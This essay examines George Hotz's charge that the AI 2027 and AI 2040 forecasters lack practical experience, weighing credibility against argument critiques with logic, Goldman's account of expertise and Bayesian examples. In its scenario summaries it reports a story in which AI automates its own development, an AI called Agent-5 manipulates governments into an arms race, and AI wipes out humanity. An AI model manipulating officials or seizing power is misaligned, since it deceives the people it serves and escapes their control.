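# The charge that AI forecasters are detached from physical reality, and the evidence that bears on it

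## The charge and the forecasters it is aimed at

AI forecasters estimate when artificial intelligence will match or surpass human abilities, and what will happen afterwards. Some critics object to the forecasters themselves, saying they have built nothing physical and talk mainly to each other. The best-known targets of this criticism work for the AI Futures Project, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that published the scenarios AI 2027 in April 2025 and AI 2040 in July 2026.

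George Hotz put the charge bluntly on 11 July 2026, two days after AI 2040 appeared. Hotz, an American programmer who blogs as geohot, founded comma.ai and tinygrad. The first sells a driver-assistance device for cars, and the second is a software framework for neural networks. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), he recalls that he "used to be one of these people". He had read Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, and expected machines to start improving themselves very quickly. Then he "joined the real world and actually tried to do things". His company ships a product about as complex as a mobile phone, and he found the work very hard because so many small details can go wrong. He would like to see the AI 2040 forecasters try to change a bicycle tyre, and suspects they would struggle even with a superintelligent ChatGPT to help.

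Behind the joke is Hotz's argument that a shortage of intelligence holds up only a few things. He says work is delayed when suppliers send the wrong part, a component fails after twenty minutes, or a chip warps in the oven that solders it to its board. In his experience human slowness is seldom the cause, and he cites sea freight and chip-making as examples. AI 2040 includes a picture of a datacentre in the ocean, about which he asks, "Did you consider the barnacles?" He accepts that machines, or some hybrid of machine and human, will probably succeed humanity in the long run, but he rejects a "hard takeoff", a jump from ordinary to overwhelming AI within a short time. A good part of the post is political. He regards the international consortium in AI 2040 as a world government, and he wants AI that runs on its owner's machine and obeys its owner. Whether that complaint is right doesn't depend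 on how much practical experience the forecasters have.

geohot's *I love LLMs, I hate hype* (2026), posted the following day, makes the social half of the charge clearer. Hotz mocks the idea that anyone who is not in San Francisco "and at the right parties" will miss the moment when everything changes, and he complains of a "certain cult" that claims credit for things that would happen without it. He also describes himself as giddy about AI, to which he has devoted his career since 2014. He does not claim much rigour, and the footer of his blog describes it as "A home for poorly researched ideas that I find myself repeating a lot anyway". He has first-hand experience of shipping one kind of hardware, but his view of the AI 2040 forecasters' practical skills is only a suspicion.

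### What the two documents claim

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) opened with the prediction that superhuman AI would have a larger effect than the Industrial Revolution within a decade. Researchers call AI that changes the economy and society on at least that scale transformative AI. The forecast was that this would come about through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs because AI systems do the research that improves AI. That process ends in superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

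Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, drew the steps on a whiteboard for a New York Times columnist, whose article The Star also ran as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). If trends held, he said, AI would become a superhuman coder in early 2027 and, by the middle of that year, a superhuman AI researcher able to direct teams of AI coders and make discoveries. In late 2027 or early 2028, it would know more than any human about building advanced AI and would automate its own development. Superintelligence would follow soon after.

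AI 2027 tells this as a story about an invented company, OpenBrain, and its successive AI systems. The first, Agent-1, is trained with 4 × 10^27 arithmetic operations, 200 times the paper's figure for GPT-4. By late 2027 its descendant Agent-4 is making a year's worth of research breakthroughs every week. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the leading developers slow down and one in which they race on and AI wipes out humanity.

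Most of those steps take place inside computers, although the computers need very large datacentres. Factories and robots become important afterwards. An objection about supply chains, like the one about the tyre, therefore applies much more strongly to a robot economy than to a program that writes programs. AI Futures Project itself puts less trust in the later part of the story. It starts its role-playing exercise in the story's April 2027 because, according to its *About Us* page, that is the last point that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction".

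There has been a good deal of confusion about how firmly AI 2027 predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a loose term for AI at about the human level) would arrive in 2027. Its stated goal was "predictive accuracy". In November 2025 its authors added a note to the front page saying that 2027 had been their modal year for AGI and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The mode is the single most likely year, while the median is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20 percent chance and spreads the other 80 percent thinly over the following decades has 2027 as the mode, but thinks AGI is four times as likely to arrive after 2027 as during it.

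A footnote in AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which also appears in a reposted copy, makes the same distinction and adds that the authors disagreed about dates. One of them, in a comment under the blog post *My AI predictions for 2027*, called the scenario roughly an "80th percentile aggressiveness prediction", meaning that this author had thought events were about 80 percent likely to move more slowly. Eli Lifland, another of the five authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail.

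Still, critics had some reason to read AI 2027 as a flat prediction. Kokotajlo told the New York Times in spring 2025 that "we predict" AI agents better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so", and the quotation does not include a later median. A fair test of AI 2027 has to use the probabilities its authors wrote down as well as their story.

AI Futures Project's launch post, *AI 2040*, describes the scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Its full title is AI 2040: Plan A, and Plan A is a deal between governments. In the story, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the authors want a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries develop AI slowly and in the open, and Kokotajlo wants the companies to disclose everything except the model weights (the numbers that make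 up a trained system). The authors do not expect governments to do this, and their own estimates of the chance range from 3 to 15 percent, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), a secondary summary.

AI 2040 does make some predictions, though. One is the date of 2030. Another is how much a shortage of computing power would slow the intelligence explosion. The plan depends on this effect, and in *Plan A*, a follow-up post, lead author Larsen (2026) gives the team's best guess that a tenfold cut in computing power would make the explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. A commenter on the launch post quoted a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, even with the slowdown in force. (The footnote said "200x orders of magnitude", which the commenter took for a slip.) Growth of that size would require many factories.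 Hotz's objection therefore applies to estimates like these in AI 2040, but not to the recommendation itself.

### What the authors have done

Five people signed AI 2027. Six signed AI 2040, according to a list by a member of the Effective Altruism Forum in the forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread*. Four people signed both. The details in the table come from the AI Futures Project's team page and the AI 2027 pages, except those for Ryan Greenblatt, who is not on the project's staff. His come from *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who admires the team's record and reviewed AI 2027 before publication.

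| Author | Signed | Background described |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Both | Governance research and scenario planning at OpenAI; wrote an AI scenario in 2021 for the years to 2026 |
| Eli Lifland | Both | Research on AI robustness; worked on Elicit, an AI research assistant; co-created TextAttack, a software framework; first, later second, on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard |
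| Thomas Larsen | Both | Safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group |
| Romeo Dean | Both | Computer science at Harvard with a focus on security and hardware; forecasts the production and use of AI chips |
| Scott Alexander | AI 2027 | Blogger; rewrote the team's material as a narrative |
| Brendan Halstead | AI 2040 | Finishing a mathematics degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; forecasts AI capabilities |
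| Ryan Greenblatt | AI 2040 | Chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation; second of 413 entries for accuracy in AI forecasting in 2025 |

These people have some kinds of practical experience. One worked inside a leading AI laboratory, at least one has built software that other people use, and several have founded or run organisations. Dean has studied hardware, although a degree in the subject is not the same as production experience. Their biographies include no experience of manufacturing, construction, electronics assembly, freight or laboratory bench work.

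That omission is weak evidence, because the biographies are only a few sentences each and the project wrote them to show why a reader should trust its forecasts about AI. They would probably not have mentioned a summer in a machine shop. They also leave out more important facts, such as that Alexander is a psychiatrist and that Kokotajlo was a graduate student in philosophy. Hotz may be right that the authors have never shipped a physical product, but somebody would have to ask them to find out.

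Larsen, one of the authors, wrote the day after the launch that American domestic governance was "further outside our domains of expertise" and that he would welcome better proposals from others. He made no similar remark in that passage about factories or supply chains.

### Other versions of the charge

Ali Farhadi, the chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, reviewed AI 2027 for the New York Times article. He said that he was in favour of forecasts in general but that this one did not seem "grounded in scientific evidence, or the reality of how things are evolving in AI". Farhadi and Hotz both appeal to reality, but Farhadi meant the state of AI research, which the forecasters know a good deal about, and he was criticising the forecast rather than the people who made it. The article does not include which evidence he found missing.

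Its writer took a position between the two sides. He thought powerful AI was coming soon and pointed out that large Silicon Valley companies were already planning for a world beyond AGI. But he doubted that superhuman coders would automatically pick up the other skills they needed, and he was wary of forecasts that included no major bottlenecks.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about language models, called AI 2027 a work of fiction in his 2025 piece *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, but he also wrote that its authors "have chops" and deserve a hearing. He found it inexcusable that they had failed to reckon with the field's "immense history of broken promises and delays". He recalled that in 2012 people expected driverless cars everywhere by 2017, and in 2023 they expected an end to hallucinations (confident false statements by language models) within months. Google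 showed Duplex, a system that makes telephone calls for users, in 2018, and seven years later it had still not fully materialised.

This is an argument from base rates. If earlier promises in a field came late, a forecaster should expect the next ones to come late too, unless there is reason to think something has changed. The authors would answer that something has, since their case rests on AI speeding up AI research. Their dated predictions can be checked to see whether it has done so on schedule.

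Marcus also calculated the scenario's odds, supposing that it needs eight independent events, each with a 1 in 20 chance. The chance of all eight is then 0.05^8, or about 4 in 100 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but he chose the 1 in 20 for illustration and assumed independence for simplicity. The independence assumption is the weak point, because an AI system that does excellent research would make several of the later steps more likely at once. Its authors had also called the scenario "one of many possible futures", and any story with so much detail has a tiny chance of coming true in full. It is harder to answer Marcus's other point, that if the first research agents come late, every later step will be delayed too.

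In a footnote, Marcus quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose criticism comes closest to Hotz's. Davis was responding to a passing prediction in AI 2027 that AI would have PhD-level knowledge of every field by the end of 2025. He wrote that he often gets the sense that people who say such things "have no idea what constitutes expert-level knowledge" outside, possibly, computer science. The missing experience here is broader than workshop skill and covers whatever a working chemist or historian can do that a well-read outsider cannot.

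The complaint about insularity has also come from within effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has warned of dangers from AI for years. Kokotajlo and Lifland both have ties to it. In April 2025, shortly after AI 2027 appeared, one critic told an effective altruist audience that the people most committed to the view that AGI is near seemed insular and intolerant of disagreement, even gentle criticism. The critic said they seemed less like a scientific community than a subculture whose members excite each other with ever shorter timelines.

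Other participants called this uncharitable. One pointed to the detail in AI 2027 and its research supplements, and argued that the three most-cited AI scientists also had fairly short timelines. The critic looked them up and found that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had both said 5 to 20 years in 2023, Bengio with 95 percent confidence and Hinton with 50. The website offered as evidence for Ilya Sutskever gave no date. The critic also thought the supplements turned intuitions into numbers. The authors guess, for example, that humans without AI help would need 2 to 15 years for one of the steps, but an equally well-informed person might guess 20 to 150. By then the two sides were arguing about the forecast itself, and neither had produced evidence on how often the forecasters listen to outsiders.

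Some facts about the AI Futures Project bear on the charge. It is funded mainly by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor, and in 2025 its office was a room in Constellation, a Berkeley co-working space shared with several AI safety organisations. Against the charge, AI 2027 reports that more than 100 people gave feedback on it, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical work. The project also offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

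The acknowledgements list Bengio and Marcus among the reviewers, so the draft reached at least one firm opponent, Marcus. He says he read "a little piece" of it, so he may not have received the whole draft. The acknowledgements don't give the reviewers' occupations, so it is unclear how many had ever run a factory.

### Four claims to test

Hotz and the other critics run several claims together, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the next. A forecaster with no workshop experience might still look up how long a chip plant takes to build and put the right figure into a model. An engineer might leave it out. It is more useful to take the claims one at a time:

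- **The authors lack practical experience.** Work histories would settle this, if the authors published fuller ones. Whether such experience makes anyone a better forecaster of AI is a further question, and it needs a comparison between forecasters who have it and forecasters who do not.

- **They hear too few outsiders.** The evidence here is about who reads the drafts, who pays for the work, where the authors get their assumptions, and whether criticism from elsewhere has ever changed a number.

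- **Their documents leave out physical constraints.** Anyone can check this by reading the scenarios and supplements for construction times, materials, shipping and machine capacity, and then by asking whether the figures are realistic.

- **Their predictions fail.** This needs all of the authors' dated predictions, the wrong ones included, and the same treatment for their critics. AI 2027 is full of suitable material. AI 2040 offers less, because a plan that governments ignore has not failed as a prediction, and only the estimates inside it can turn out right or wrong.

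## Criticising the author and criticising the argument

The claims about practical experience and about outsiders concern the authors, while the claim about physical constraints concerns what they wrote. A credibility critique, such as "They have never run a factory", is an objection to relying on a person's judgement, based on their experience, incentives, social setting or record. An argument critique, such as "A factory takes longer to build than they assume", is an objection to a premise, an inference or a number in what the person says.

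One way to tell criticism of the author from criticism of the argument is to imagine other names on the document. If six retired plant managers had signed AI 2040, nobody could complain about their lack of factory experience, but any error in its construction times would remain.

A failed prediction counts against both the argument and the author. If a scenario puts an event in 2026 and the year passes without it, that part of the scenario is wrong, and readers have reason to trust the author's next date less.

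### Five of Hotz's claims

Hotz mixes the two kinds freely, as bloggers do. The table sorts five claims from his two posts of July 2026.

| Claim | Kind of critique | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI 2040 authors would struggle to change a bicycle tyre | Credibility | The authors, a bicycle and a spare tyre |
| A chip takes three months to make, and people hardly affect the speed | Argument | Production records from chip plants |
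| No amount of high-quality AI output can turn lead into gold | Argument | Whether a scenario needs something that physics rules out |
| People who take credit for AI progress have a financial incentive to do so | Credibility | Who pays them, and for what |
| AI 2027 came partly true because people believed it | Both | What governments and companies would have done without it |

Hotz's claim about chips would be just as strong if he had never shipped a device. So would his remark that cheap freight from China spends three weeks on a boat, which an AI on board can't speed up. Whether waits like these would hold back a whole economy is a separate question.

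Hotz's line about lead and gold follows a comparison with *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel in which an AI discovers a quantum trick for manipulating matter. This is a fair objection to any forecast that needs such a trick, but he doesn't identify one in AI 2040.

In his second post, geohot attributes AI progress mostly to Moore's law (the long-running increase in the number of transistors on a chip) and to general progress in computing. He thinks some people don't want the public to find this out, because the public might stop giving them billions of dollars. This claim is about the leading AI companies and their valuations. The AI Futures Project relies on donations, so a reader would need separate evidence about its incentives. Even then, evidence about incentives wouldn't establish what causes AI progress.

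Geohot claims that AI 2027 fulfilled itself. In his example, forecasters warn about AI, governments regulate it, and the forecasters then count the regulation as a success. If he is right, that success is poor evidence of foresight. But a prediction that comes true because people believed it has still come true, so this complaint cannot also show that AI 2027 was wrong.

### When facts about an author are relevant

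Introductions to logic usually treat an attack on a person as a fallacy, the *argumentum ad hominem*. Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* sets out the three textbook types. The abusive type points out a fault of character or intellect, and the circumstantial type alleges self-interest or dogmatic bias. The *tu quoque* ("you too") answers a criticism by saying that the critic has done the same thing. Hotz's tyre remark is mostly abusive, and his remark about billions of dollars is circumstantial. Answering Hotz's point about chips by listing his own bad predictions would be a *tu quoque*.

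Hitchcock does not think there is a fallacy here. Douglas Walton, a philosopher at the University of Winnipeg, took a more moderate view in his book *Media Argumentation*. According to Scientific American, he held that such attacks are usually fallacious but can be legitimate when a person's character is relevant to the point at issue. He saw these fallacies as corrupted versions of good arguments. By his standard, the tyre remark is irrelevant to how long a chip takes to make, but it might be relevant to whether to accept the authors' unexplained guess about how fast robots could build a factory.

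This distinction can be hard to maintain in practice. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases, particularly unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant.

In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman, a philosopher then at the University of Arizona, gave a fuller account of when to rely on other people's word. He considered a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and cannot judge the subject directly. He started with simpler cases, including one in which you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed and hear somebody describe the make and colour of each passing car. You have some reason to believe the descriptions. If you then open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded and not facing the road, you no longer have that reason.

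That credibility critique works completely because the speaker had no way of knowing. Hotz makes the same kind of charge when he suggests that people who have never dealt with suppliers have no way of knowing how long things take. The comparison is imperfect because a forecaster can look up delivery times, while the blindfolded speaker has no way to check the traffic.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

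- the arguments that each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- assessments by third parties, including qualifications and work experience
- interests and biases
- past track record.

Most of the list concerns the experts themselves, and Goldman thinks that even the arguments usually help a novice indirectly. A novice who can check the premises and see that they support the conclusion has direct justification for believing it. More often, the novice sees only that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and infers that the first knows more. Goldman warns that this inference needs care, because a practised debater or a well-coached witness can look better informed than they are.

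Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can know whether it is true, and exoteric if novices can find out too. An esoteric statement can later become exoteric. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether it happens. Because novices can check predictions in this way, Goldman thinks that track records may be their best evidence, when they can get them.

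Interests can also matter a good deal. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A gap that large is a good reason to be cautious about a company's study when nothing else is known about it, but a doctor cannot judge from the gap whether a particular drug works.

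On agreement, Goldman argues that a second expert adds nothing if he or she would follow the first just as readily into error as into truth. (David Coady disputes the general principle, in *When experts disagree*.)

Goldman also sets aside people with practical skills, such as violinists and billiards players, to concentrate on people who know a lot about a subject and can answer new questions in it, though he admits that the boundary isn't sharp. Changing a tyre is a practical skill, while forecasting AI mainly requires the second kind of expertise. Hotz's test therefore measures one kind to cast doubt on the other, which is reasonable only if the two are correlated.

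*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later paper on Goldman's question, describes two broad ways for a novice to decide whom to believe: try to assess the issue, or try to assess the people. Goldman and his successors chose to assess the people, because a novice who tries to settle the issue starts well behind the experts.

### When the argument is open to inspection

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose views Hotz says he used to share, gives the opposite advice in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising statement about rocks. A listener gives the geologist's statement a 90 percent chance of being true and the boy's 10 percent. Then both present full technical cases that are equally good, with references that check out. If the listener can follow the cases, most of the geologist's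 advantage disappears.

The reasoning is the same as for a wet pavement. Suppose a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90 percent of the time when the sprinkler is on. Somebody who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 percent. Somebody who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90 percent, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night only matters through its effect on the sprinkler. Yudkowsky treats expert opinion in the same way. The truth of a claim produces evidence, and the evidence produces the expert's belief. For a reader who already has the evidence,

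P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

Once the argument is known, the expert's opinion does not change the probability that the claim is true. Probability theorists say that the argument "screens off" the authority.

Yudkowsky adds two caveats, and both help Hotz. Good authorities are more likely to know about counterevidence that the argument leaves out. And a reader without the same thirty years of experience may lack the intuitions needed to judge how strong a step is. For example, an engineer who has waited for late parts may notice that a schedule allows no time for them, which a reader could miss even after checking every figure.

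In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson objected that people rarely present a full technical case to an audience able to understand it, and that the arguments they do present are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people generally give authority too much credit. He made an exception for global warming, where there are so many relevant observations that a reader will do worse by checking them alone than by working out whom to trust.

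A long AI scenario falls between the geologist's proof and the climate, because some parts are easy to check, such as a construction time with a reference, and others are guesses. In AI 2040, a tenfold cut in computing power slows an intelligence explosion sixfold, so one that would otherwise take one year takes six. Anyone can check that multiplication, but the sixfold figure is a guess. A reader who uses it is taking the team's word for it, so it is reasonable to ask about the team's experience again.

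The relevant experience depends on what the forecaster is guessing. Having run experiments at an AI laboratory would help in guessing how computing power affects AI research, while a career in manufacturing would add little. The reverse is true for guessing how long a robot factory needs to build its own replacement. A charge of inexperience is therefore more useful when it specifies which guess it applies to.

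### A worked example

Readers can use probability theory to work out how far a successful credibility critique should move them. Suppose a reader thinks a forecast has a 20 percent chance of being true before hearing anyone else's opinion of it. A group of forecasters then endorses it. The reader believes this group endorses 80 percent of true claims of this kind and 40 percent of false ones.

Out of 100 such claims, 20 are true, and the group endorses 16 of them. The other 80 are false, and the group endorses 32 of those. Of the 48 endorsed claims, 16 are true, so the forecast now has a 33 percent chance of being true.

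Next, a critic convinces the reader that the group is far less choosy than it seemed and endorses 75 percent of false claims. Out of every 100 claims, the group still endorses 16 true ones, but it also endorses 60 false ones, so 21 percent of the claims it endorses (16 of 76) are true.

As a general rule, which Goldman also uses, the reader divides the chance of an endorsement if the claim is true by the chance of an endorsement if the claim is false, then multiplies the original odds by this ratio. If a claim has a 20 percent chance of being true, its odds are 1 to 4, and a ratio of 2 raises them to 1 to 2, or 33 percent.

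| True claims endorsed | False claims endorsed | Ratio | Chance after endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 2 | 33% |
| 80% | 75% | 1.07 | 21% |
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 20% |
| 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 11% |

The critic has removed nearly all the support that the group's opinion gave the claim. The reader's estimate returns to about 20 percent, where it started, because the critic hasn't challenged the other evidence behind that figure. Discrediting the group's testimony does not show that the claim is false, so a reader who never relied on the group has no reason to change their estimate.

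To push the chance well below 20 percent, a critic needs an argument against the forecast itself or evidence, like that in the last row, that the group endorses false claims more often than true ones. Showing that its members are careless isn't enough, because careless people still endorse some true claims.

An important exception arises when inexperienced people tend to err in a known direction, because learning that a forecaster is inexperienced is then a reason to correct the forecast in the other direction. If people who have never built a factory typically expect construction to take half as long as it does, a reader could turn their estimate of two years into four. Hotz's account of changing his mind fits this pattern, since he expected very fast progress until he tried to make things. But this is one man's recollection. To justify a correction, someone would have to compare many estimates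 with what happened, for people with and without the experience.

Even a well-founded correction for forecasters' inexperience applies only to figures they guessed. If they took their two-year estimate from the records of recent construction projects, their inexperience has not shortened it. The estimate already includes the delays in those projects, so doubling it would count them twice.

Some critics of AI forecasters address only how far to trust them. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is about how far readers should defer to Yudkowsky. In a later note, the author explained that the main claim was about what it was reasonable to believe in the early or mid-2000s. The author argued that the case for a very fast take-off had significant gaps at the time, so it was unreasonable to be very confident in one. This criticises Yudkowsky's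 judgement but leaves open whether a fast take-off will happen. It also depends on a view of how strong the old arguments were, which shows how hard it is to assess a forecaster's judgement without discussing the subject of the forecast.

### The case for judging from outside

All of this assumes that a reader can tell a good argument from a bad one. The best case for doubting that is Idle Words' *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), the text of a talk that the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb. Hotz linked to it in his second post, a month after Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended it.

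Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. A person who takes the inside view talks to them for an hour, asks all the sceptical questions, and comes away persuaded. A person who takes the outside view notices that they wear robes, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and concludes that they belong to a cult. Cegłowski thinks it is sensible to trust the outside view even when you cannot fault the argument.

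His reason is that he knows he is easily persuaded. He used to drive home through the Vermont forest listening to a late-night radio programme about conspiracies, and sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He recognised the same experience in an essay by Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote AI 2027. As a young man, Alexander believed each crackpot history he read, then believed the rebuttal, and so on. Because the histories contradicted one another, Alexander decided that he could not trust his own judgement of them.

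The Bayesian calculation supports this. Suppose a clever advocate can convince a listener of 90 percent of true claims and 85 percent of false ones. If the listener starts out thinking a claim is 20 percent likely to be true, being convinced should raise that estimate to only 21 percent. Yudkowsky's rule doesn't help here, because an argument can replace authority only for someone able to judge it. And Cegłowski thinks many believers in superintelligence are "freakishly smart" and can out-argue most people.

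He also says that AI risk is "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test by experiment with 2016 technology. Listeners are most likely to miss a mistake in a long chain of abstract reasoning with no tests along the way.

Three months later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Larsen once worked, published *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). It accepts that readers should count it against an idea that it looks cranky, but only until they have heard the arguments. It gives the example of flight. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost, and could have done better by looking at the physics and engineering.

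The reply also argues that a good objection should work only against false claims. A personal attack works equally well on a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and one who says that it is 5, whereas showing that a statement implies 0 = 1 works only on the second. The reply adds that the outside view will reject every true claim that is unprecedented. It suggests that if the plant scientist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, people would have dismissed him, because almost nobody else in history could have credibly said the same.

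These are good points, but they are easier to accept in hindsight. Someone who bet against every inventor of a flying machine would have lost on the Wright brothers but won most of the bets. The reply answers that missing every "first" is tolerable when a failed experiment does little harm, and disastrous when it does a lot. That is a reason to take precautions against a danger that has perhaps a 20 percent chance of being real, but it isn't evidence that the chance is higher than 20 percent.

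The reply does not really address the listener who cannot judge the arguments. Its advice is to "wade into the messy inside-view arguments", which Cegłowski says he can't safely do. MIRI does concede that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI is "a huge problem".

Cegłowski's outside evidence also varies in strength. On Goldman's account, the visitors' habit of speaking in unison matters because it suggests that the testimony of ten of them adds little to the testimony of one. Their robes matter much less. Elsewhere in the talk, Cegłowski complains that the belief makes people grandiose and megalomaniacal, and that rich men come to think they are Batman. He may be right, but a true belief can have those effects too. MIRI compares judging the belief by them to setting the budget for nuclear security according to one's opinion of the physicist Leo Szilard's temperament.

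The talk also contains eleven arguments about AI itself. In one of them, Cegłowski says that if you stranded Intel's best chip designers on a desert island, it would be centuries before they could start making microchips again. MIRI answers that a server farm could hold villages of Einsteins, who would share what they learned and have all of human knowledge to start from. This is much closer to the dispute over AI 2040 than anything about robes, and a reader can follow it without forming an opinion of either author. (Cegłowski mentions, too, that physicists did learn to turn base metals into gold, although it comes out radioactive. Hotz might have picked a different impossibility.)

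His opening example also favours examining the argument. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos worked through the nuclear reactions to check whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire, and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could be confident because they understood the laws involved fairly well, and nobody has comparable laws for intelligence. His caution is reasonable for the part of a forecast that concerns intelligence, but has less force for shipping times and chip production, where there are records.

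### Patel and the "real job"

A reader called Jim put a version of Hotz's charge to Dwarkesh Patel, an American podcaster, in November 2026. Patel had published an essay explaining why he expected superintelligence by 2030, and Jim asked in the comments whether Patel had "a real job" in which he used AI every day. Jim guessed that he did not, "because I do, and this is not what I am seeing at all".

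Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, began by answering a question about himself. He said that he used AI every day, but that it was "debatable" whether he had a real job. He added that for a year and a half he had been one of the main people arguing that current models cannot learn in the way that workers do, and that this limits their usefulness. The dates fit, since he published an essay in June 2025 that called continual learning "a huge bottleneck".

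The rest of Patel's answer was about AI, and he agreed with much of what Jim said. He thinks that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that anyone who expects GPT-6 to automate all office work is wrong. But he thinks AI research is unusual because, like mathematics, it offers many measures of progress that a computer can check, so AI could become very good at it while remaining poor at ordinary jobs. He forecasts that such systems would make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that AI would then be as general as a person.

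The most useful part of Jim's comment was its ending, "This is not what I am seeing." This observation about AI at work would count as evidence even if Jim were unemployed and had heard it from a friend. But it covers only one workplace and the systems of 2026, and Patel's forecast is compatible with AI disappointing in some offices. To challenge the forecast, Jim would have to dispute the step from better research to better AI in general.

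Cindy Wu, another critic whom Patel answered, did dispute it. She wrote that somebody has to define a measure before an AI can improve on it, and that turning vague ideas into measures that AI cannot cheat is most of the work of making AGI. Patel replied that some good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also said that he and a Princeton student had compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and synthetic text, work that machine-learning researchers do without expertise in other fields. Patel's reply may or may not answer Wu's objection, but the two could debate it without bringing up each other's jobs.

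### Whether one absurd premise sinks a scenario

In *Superintelligence soon*, James Pethokoukis (2026), who writes a newsletter in favour of economic growth and new technology, adapted a doctrine from American courts to judge AI 2040. The doctrine, *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, allows a jury to disregard all of a witness's testimony if the witness has lied about one material fact. Under his variant, *absurdum in uno, absurdum in omnibus*, readers may treat a whole scenario as absurd if one of its key premises is plainly absurd. He was "kind of" at that point with AI 2040, and thought its economic argument was weak even for someone who accepted the technological one.

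The rule works for a chain in which every step depends on the one before. Take five steps, each with an 80 percent chance if the previous one has happened. The chance of reaching the end is 0.8^5, or 33 percent. If one step's chance is only 1 percent, the chance of reaching the end falls to 0.4 percent.

An absurd claim does not discredit claims that are independent of it. If five independent claims each have an 80 percent chance of being true and one drops to 1 percent, the other four stay at 80 percent. Even in a chain, an absurd step does not make the earlier steps less likely unless they would inevitably lead to it. The robot economy comes last in AI 2027, so proof that it is impossible would not make the superhuman programmers less likely.

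AI 2040 recommends a treaty to restrict computing power. That recommendation depends on its estimate of how much a shortage of computing power slows AI research, but not on its footnote about 200-fold growth in world output. The footnote could be absurd and the estimate still about right. If the estimate were far too high, however, the treaty would gain very little time.

A weaker version of Pethokoukis's rule does apply to separate claims. The courtroom doctrine is about honesty, and a forecaster who makes a bad assumption has not lied. But if readers find a bad assumption, they have some evidence that the forecaster was also careless with the guesses they can't check, and they can reasonably trust those guesses less. As in the worked example, this moves readers back towards what they would have thought without the forecaster.

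Readers also need a standard for calling a forecast "absurd". MIRI points out that an accurate forecast written at the start of the Industrial Revolution would have had to include a few extreme-sounding predictions. A ridiculous-sounding growth rate is not enough reason to reject a scenario. Needing more steel, electricity or chips than anyone could produce in the time is enough, but showing this requires production figures.

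## What the forecasts say about factories, materials and time

Most of AI 2027's production figures are easy to miss because they are in an appendix about how quickly a robot economy could double in size. The appendix describes an industrial explosion, which is rapid growth of physical production once robots and AI can build more factories and robots with little human labour. In the story, this follows the intelligence explosion, which runs mostly on software research and needs computing power. An industrial explosion also needs mines, machines and transport.

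### Robots and factories in AI 2027

The robots appear in the ending where the leading developers keep racing. By mid-2028 the most advanced AI, Agent-5, thinks about 200 times as fast as a person, so it does a century of thinking in six months. It convinces the American armed forces that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs convince Beijing of the same about the United States. Both countries then create special economic zones, where AI plans production, the authorities waive the usual rules, and investors spend trillions of dollars.

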